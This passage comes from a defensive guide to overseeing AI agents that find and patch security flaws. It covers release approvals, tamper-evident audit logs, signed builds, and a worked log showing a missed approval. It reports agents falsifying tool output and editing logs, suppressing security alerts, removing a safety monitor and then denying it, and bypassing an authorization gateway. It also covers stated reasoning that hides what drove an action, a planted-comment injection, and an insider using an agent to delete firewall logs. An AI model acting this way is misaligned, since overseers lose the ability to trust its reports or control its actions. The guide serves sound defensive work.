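4. **Finish the review.** Two people carry out the full review on the next working day. If they haven't approved the patch by the end of that day, the deployment program turns the block back on and restores the old code.

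In this case, the block is probably enough. The other seven types of request still work, so the company can leave the faulty one off until Monday and review the patch as usual. The third step is for when the company can't block a flaw without shutting down the whole service, or when attackers get around the block.

The emergency patch goes out from a separate branch, so every change to the main code still needs approval from two people. Because the on-call approver records the decision, no patch reaches production without a documented approval.

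Czarniak recommends that automated containment follow fixed, tested procedures even when AI helps assess the situation. The block should therefore be an ordinary switch, not something an agent invents during an attack. A manager should also review each use of the emergency route. If the team uses it every week, the normal route is probably too slow.

### When a person can watch instead of approving

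Releasing with a human on the loop is easiest to defend for suppliers' updates to ordinary laptops and servers. The supplier has tested them, many other customers run them, and the company can update a few of its own machines first. Safety-critical systems need human approval before release, as the NCSC's exception implies, because a faulty patch could injure someone before anyone rolls it back.

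For an agent's patch to the company's own code, the case depends on the damage a mistake could do before someone stops it. The company could let the first stage start without a deployment approval if all of these are true:

- A person has reviewed and merged the patch.
- The patch doesn't touch stored data, login, permissions, payments or encryption.
- The release starts with 1% of systems, and a person approves the move to all of them.
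- The company has shown that its health measures detect the faults this kind of patch is likely to cause.
- A named engineer is awake, has the halt control and can respond well before the stage ends.
- A temporary block is ready in case a rollback reopens the flaw.

A patch that limits the length of file names in a reporting tool could meet these conditions. If the patch rejects legitimate names, a few users see an error, the measures register the error, and the old code is restored. The invoice patch fails the second condition because it changes permissions.

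The company needs to test the fourth and fifth conditions with a rehearsal. Once a quarter, it could release a version with a harmless fault to a few systems that serve only made-up customers, without telling the engineer on duty when. If the first stage lasts 60 minutes and the engineer halts the release after 10, the arrangement works. If the alert goes unread for two hours, a real release would already have reached the next stage, and the company should go back to requiring approval before the first stage.

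## Recording who or what made each decision

The audit log has to show already who approved the invoice patch if an auditor asks a month after it goes live. By then the controller has deleted the sandbox, the agent may run on a newer model, and the engineers may remember the decision differently. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent can act differently on identical prompts, so repeating the work won't show who approved the patch either.

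### What the log has to answer

An investigator needs to know what ran, what it ran on, which model produced it, who authorized it, and what happened. Authority is usually the hardest to trace because an engineer starts a job, the agent divides it into steps, the controller passes on a command, and another system carries it out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking authority at each tool call, when an agent asks another system to do something. A valid credential identifies the account that made the call, but not whose request the agent was carrying out. The paper says people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and challenge it afterwards. Few of the deployments it reviewed reliably allow all three.

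Every entry in the invoice company's log has the same core fields: the time, the person who started the job, the agent's account, the model version, the prompt, the tool call with its settings, hashes of the files involved, the rule that permitted the action, and the result. The model version has to be exact because a provider can update a model without changing its name, so Czarniak recommends tying the agent to a frozen release. The hashes identify the exact draft of a patch, since "the invoice patch" could mean any of several.

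The rule field shows whether an action should have gone ahead, as well as whether it did. Refused requests need entries too.

Each of the four actions adds its own fields:

| Action | What, and on what | On whose authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the exploit | Hash of the proof of concept, target and version, sandbox template | Run request, operator, system owner's permission | Test oracle's reading, changed records, blocked connections, reason the run ended |
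| Sharing the exploit | Hash of the exact file, recipient, channel | Both approvers, and any terms that limit sharing | Time of receipt, agreed publication date |
| Merging the patch | Hash of the final version, files changed, model version that proposed it | Each approver, the hash of the version they approved, the branch rules in force | Test results for the final version, hash of the merged code |
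| Deploying the patch | Hash of the build, systems in each stage, settings | Approvers, release plan | Health measures, any halt or rollback, build number on every running copy |

Czarniak's minimum record for a patch (model version, test results and the engineer who approved the merge) also applies when an agent closes a security ticket by itself. The record is enough to identify the responsible engineer, but not the version of the patch they approved.

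The log should also include what the agent read before it acted. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the chain of people and agents that passed on authority from the path that information took to reach the agent. If a comment planted in the invoice library led the agent to attempt a forbidden connection, investigators would need the information path to find the comment, because the chain of authority would lead only to the engineer who started the job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to log how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions, along with the plans it rejected. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them is responsible under the Consensus for keeping their records consistent. At the invoice company, that is the team in charge of the controller.

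### Protecting the log

An agent that can edit the log can remove the evidence of its own mistakes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents falsified tool output in more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts examined from OpenAI's July incident. The agents also changed some logs they could access, although the investigators did not see them alter the source record.

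The controller therefore writes the invoice company's log to storage in a separate account, for which the agent has no credentials. The storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones until a set date. After that date, deleting entries takes two people. SLSA similarly recommends that removing content from a project's code history require an administrator and at least one other trusted person.

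A log also misses any action that doesn't pass through the program that writes the log. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway that checks and records agents' tool calls. When an agent's built-in tools were left on, the model used those for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway. The invoice company avoids this gap by making the controller the only route for commands into the sandbox.

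Chained hashes reveal changes to the entries themselves. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

hash of entry 5 = H(contents of entry 5, hash of entry 4)

Here H is the hash function. If someone later changes entry 4, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 5. Recalculating entry 5 to hide the change breaks the link to entry 6, and so on to the end of the log.

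Someone who controls the whole database could recalculate every hash and produce a valid chain. Kodathala notes that only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere can expose this. The same copy can reveal whether someone has cut entries off the end, which also leaves a valid chain. The invoice company could send the latest hash to an outside service every hour, leaving at most an hour of entries without this protection. A chain can't show that an entry was true when the controller wrote it.

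Such logs have no settled format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one in which each record must state the agent's identity, the type of action and the outcome. The records are linked by hashes and can optionally be signed. This format would help a company combine records from different suppliers' agents, but it is a draft, not an adopted standard.

### What a signed build record proves

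A build turns source code into the files that run on a server. The build system can produce a statement listing the source version, the build process and the hash of the finished file, and sign the statement with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed the statement, and that nobody has altered it since. The invoice company can therefore link the merge to the deployment by having its deployment program refuse any build whose record doesn't name the merged version of the invoice patch.

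The signature does not show whether the code is safe, whether anyone approved it, or whether an attacker controlled the build. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), the packages had valid signed records that listed the correct repository and build process. The records were accurate, but the attackers' code was running inside the build. A similar attack in June affected at least 32 packages published under Red Hat's name. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, those packages also had valid build records, although the malicious code had bypassed review.

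A better build system would solve part of the problem. From Level 3 up, SLSA's build requirements include keeping the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps and preventing one build from influencing another. The system that built the TanStack packages didn't meet Level 3, and according to SLSA, one that did would have prevented this particular attack.

A company can also require a record from the code host. Under SLSA's source requirements, this record shows who changed a branch, when, and which controls the host enforced. If the invoice company's deployment program requires both this and the build record, it should reject code that skipped review even when the build record is genuine. Ordinary monitoring also helps. Both build runs that published the malicious TanStack packages ended in failure, so an alert for releases from failed runs could have exposed the packages within minutes.

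### The patching agent and the firewall logs

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs patches on a company's devices and has broad write access to their files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch to every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Its permissions allow both actions, even though the insider isn't in the IT group with authority over those devices.

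Narrower write access would have stopped the deletion. A patching agent has to replace program files, but it doesn't need to change a firewall's logs, so its account should not be able to. The system should also check the authority of the person making the request, so that an insider who can't delete the logs directly can't use an agent to do it.

For this case, the guidance also says to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it. The deletion needs to be a separate request. An approver who sees a single job called "security patch and cleanup" might approve all of it because the patch is urgent.

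If the company had neither the permission limit nor the rule, a separate copy of the logs would still have exposed the deletion. Suppose each device sends every firewall entry to protected storage as soon as it writes it. The agent then deletes only the local copies, and the audit log has an entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Started by | The insider's personal account |
| Prompt | The full request, including the sentence about the logs |
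| Tool call | Delete the firewall log folder on 300 devices |
| Rule that permitted it | The patching agent may write to all files |
| Approval | None required |
| Result | Deleted |

An investigator can see who made the request, how they worded it, and which permission was too broad. If the first row named only the agent and the prompt was missing, the entry would look like routine maintenance. The agencies warn about this in another scenario, in which an attacker misuses a trusted purchasing agent and the logs appear legitimate.

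An agent can do similar damage without a malicious insider. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports two cases from October 2026. One OpenAI agent was told not to send Slack messages, decided that this covered safety notifications, and suppressed automatic security alerts. Another removed a safety monitor while copying code and later wrongly denied it. OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. As with merging, limiting the agents' permissions would have been a safer control than instructing them.

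### Secrets, retention and volume

A complete record of an exploit test includes the exploit, so if everyone in the company can search the log, people can get the code even when the rules don't allow them to receive it. The invoice company's main log therefore holds only the exploit's hash and its location in restricted storage. Before writing an entry, the controller also replaces passwords and keys with labels such as "test account A's password". Labels are safer than hashes here because someone could find a short password by hashing guesses until one matched.

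Logs from the live service may contain customers' personal data, which the company may later have to erase. Deleting an entry would break the chain, so Kodathala's system encrypts the sensitive contents and, when someone has a right to erasure, clears them but keeps the entry. The chain remains checkable if it covers a hash of the encrypted contents instead of the contents themselves. After the contents are cleared, an investigator can confirm that something was recorded but cannot find out what it was.

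Czarniak advises companies to require that model providers retain none of the companies' data. If a company does this, its own log may be the only record of its prompts.

How long to keep each record depends on its size and the harm it could do if it leaked. Approvals, hashes and test results take up little space, so the invoice company keeps them for as long as any version with the patch is in use. It keeps full transcripts for a year, or longer if an investigation is open. It deletes the exploit once nobody needs it for retesting, but keeps its hash.

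Storing a full log is easier than reading it. If each of the 20 permitted runs of the invoice exploit involved 200 tool calls, the log would gain 4,000 entries, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 11 hours. Larger incidents take much longer to review. METR's full report on the July incident (2026) describes how three investigators used roughly $400,000 of model access to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data still lacked a small share of the activity.

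The invoice company keeps a short log of decisions, with one line for each approval, run, merge or release, and links each line to the full transcript. An investigator starts with the log and opens a transcript only where something looks wrong.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may not show what caused the action. Researchers test this by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions the hint when the model uses it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models disclosed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases, and an evaluation of 12 open-weight models whose stated reasoning was faithful between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Results depend on the model and the task, according to earlier work discussed in *Lie to Me*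 (2026), so one model's good score on exam questions is weak evidence that another model's stated reasoning will be faithful when it writes patches.

OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

The agent's stated reasoning is still worth keeping because it can help an investigator decide where to look. If the invoice agent writes that it needed an outside connection to download a missing package, the log should contain an error about that package and a request to a package store. If the request went somewhere else, the tool call is better evidence than the stated reason. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatic checks for mismatches between an agent's stated intentions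 and its actions.

### Accounts that hide the responsible person

If three engineers share an account called "security-team", the log can show that the account approved a patch, but not whether the same person requested and approved it. The agent already has its own account, and every approver needs a personal one too.

Even separate accounts may not show whose request an agent was carrying out. In Kodathala's system, each person signs every message to the agent with a personal key, and each tool call must cite the latest verified message. The log then links each command to a particular person's message, and text in a document carries no authority even if it is attributed to a manager. However, the signature can't show whether the person's request caused the command. If a planted comment misleads the agent during Ruth's job, the resulting command still cites Ruth's message, so the company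 needs the record of what the agent read to identify the cause.

### Finding the missing approval

The following extract from the invoice company's log covers one version of the Monday when the company fixed the flaw. Ruth started the agent's job, Omar and Ines are the code owners, and Leila is the operator on duty. Labels such as P1 stand for file hashes, and the extract leaves out model versions and prompts to save space.

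| No. | Time | Who or what | Action | File | Rule or approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:20 | Leila | Approved run request 31 | – | Operators approve sandbox runs | Valid until 13:00 |
| 2 | 10:05 | Agent, for Ruth | Ran the exploit on Release 8.2 in the sandbox | E1 | Request 31 | Returned the random number from account B's invoice |
| 3 | 10:50 | Omar | Confirmed the flaw | E1 | Reviewer's checklist | Real, severity 6.5 |
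| 4 | 11:40 | Agent, for Ruth | Opened a pull request | P1 | Agents may propose changes | Exploit failed, existing tests passed |
| 5 | 12:10 | Omar | Approved the patch | P1 | Code owner | First approval |
| 6 | 12:35 | Ines | Amended the patch to let current accountants in | P2 | Code owner | Exploit failed, all 32 combinations correct |
| 7 | 12:50 | Ines | Approved the patch | P2 | Code owner | Second approval |
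| 8 | 12:55 | Ines | Merged the patch | P2 | Two approvals, earlier ones stay valid | Merged |
| 9 | 13:20 | Omar and Leila | Approved the release | B1, built from P2 | Deployment approvers | Approved for all stages |
| 10 | 13:30 | Deployment program | Released the build in four stages | B1 | Entry 9 | On all systems by 17:30 |
| 11 | 17:40 | Ruth | Sent a private report to the library's maintainers | T1 | Approved by Omar and Leila | Received |

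Most of the day's actions were properly authorized. The exploit ran within the approved time and against the approved target. Two people approved the release, and two approved the report to the maintainers.

The merge is the exception, because the policy requires two people to approve the final version, P2, but Omar approved P1. Ines wrote the change that turned P1 into P2 and then approved it herself, so only one person agreed to the rule that lets accountants see their clients' invoices. Omar's approval of the release doesn't make up for this, because he was confirming that the company had the right build and a safe release plan, and he may never have read Ines's change.

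Czarniak's minimum record would not reveal the problem. It would contain the model version, the passed tests and the names of the two engineers who gave approval. The hash chain would be intact, because every entry would be true, and a signed build record would correctly show that B1 came from P2. An investigator would find the problem only by comparing the hash that each person approved with the hash that Ines merged.

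The code host allowed the merge because of the rule in entry 8. Company policy is that any new change cancels earlier approvals, but on Monday the host was keeping them. The investigator next checks the host's record of settings changes. It might show that an administrator turned off the cancellation setting on Friday to clear a backlog. In that case, the administrator turns it back on, Omar reviews the difference between P1 and P2, and someone searches for every other merge since Friday in which the code changed after an approval.

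The company can also automate the comparison by having the deployment program check, before each release, that two different people approved the exact version in the build and that at least one of them didn't write the last change. On this Monday, the program would have stopped the release at 13:30 and sent Omar a request to review P2.
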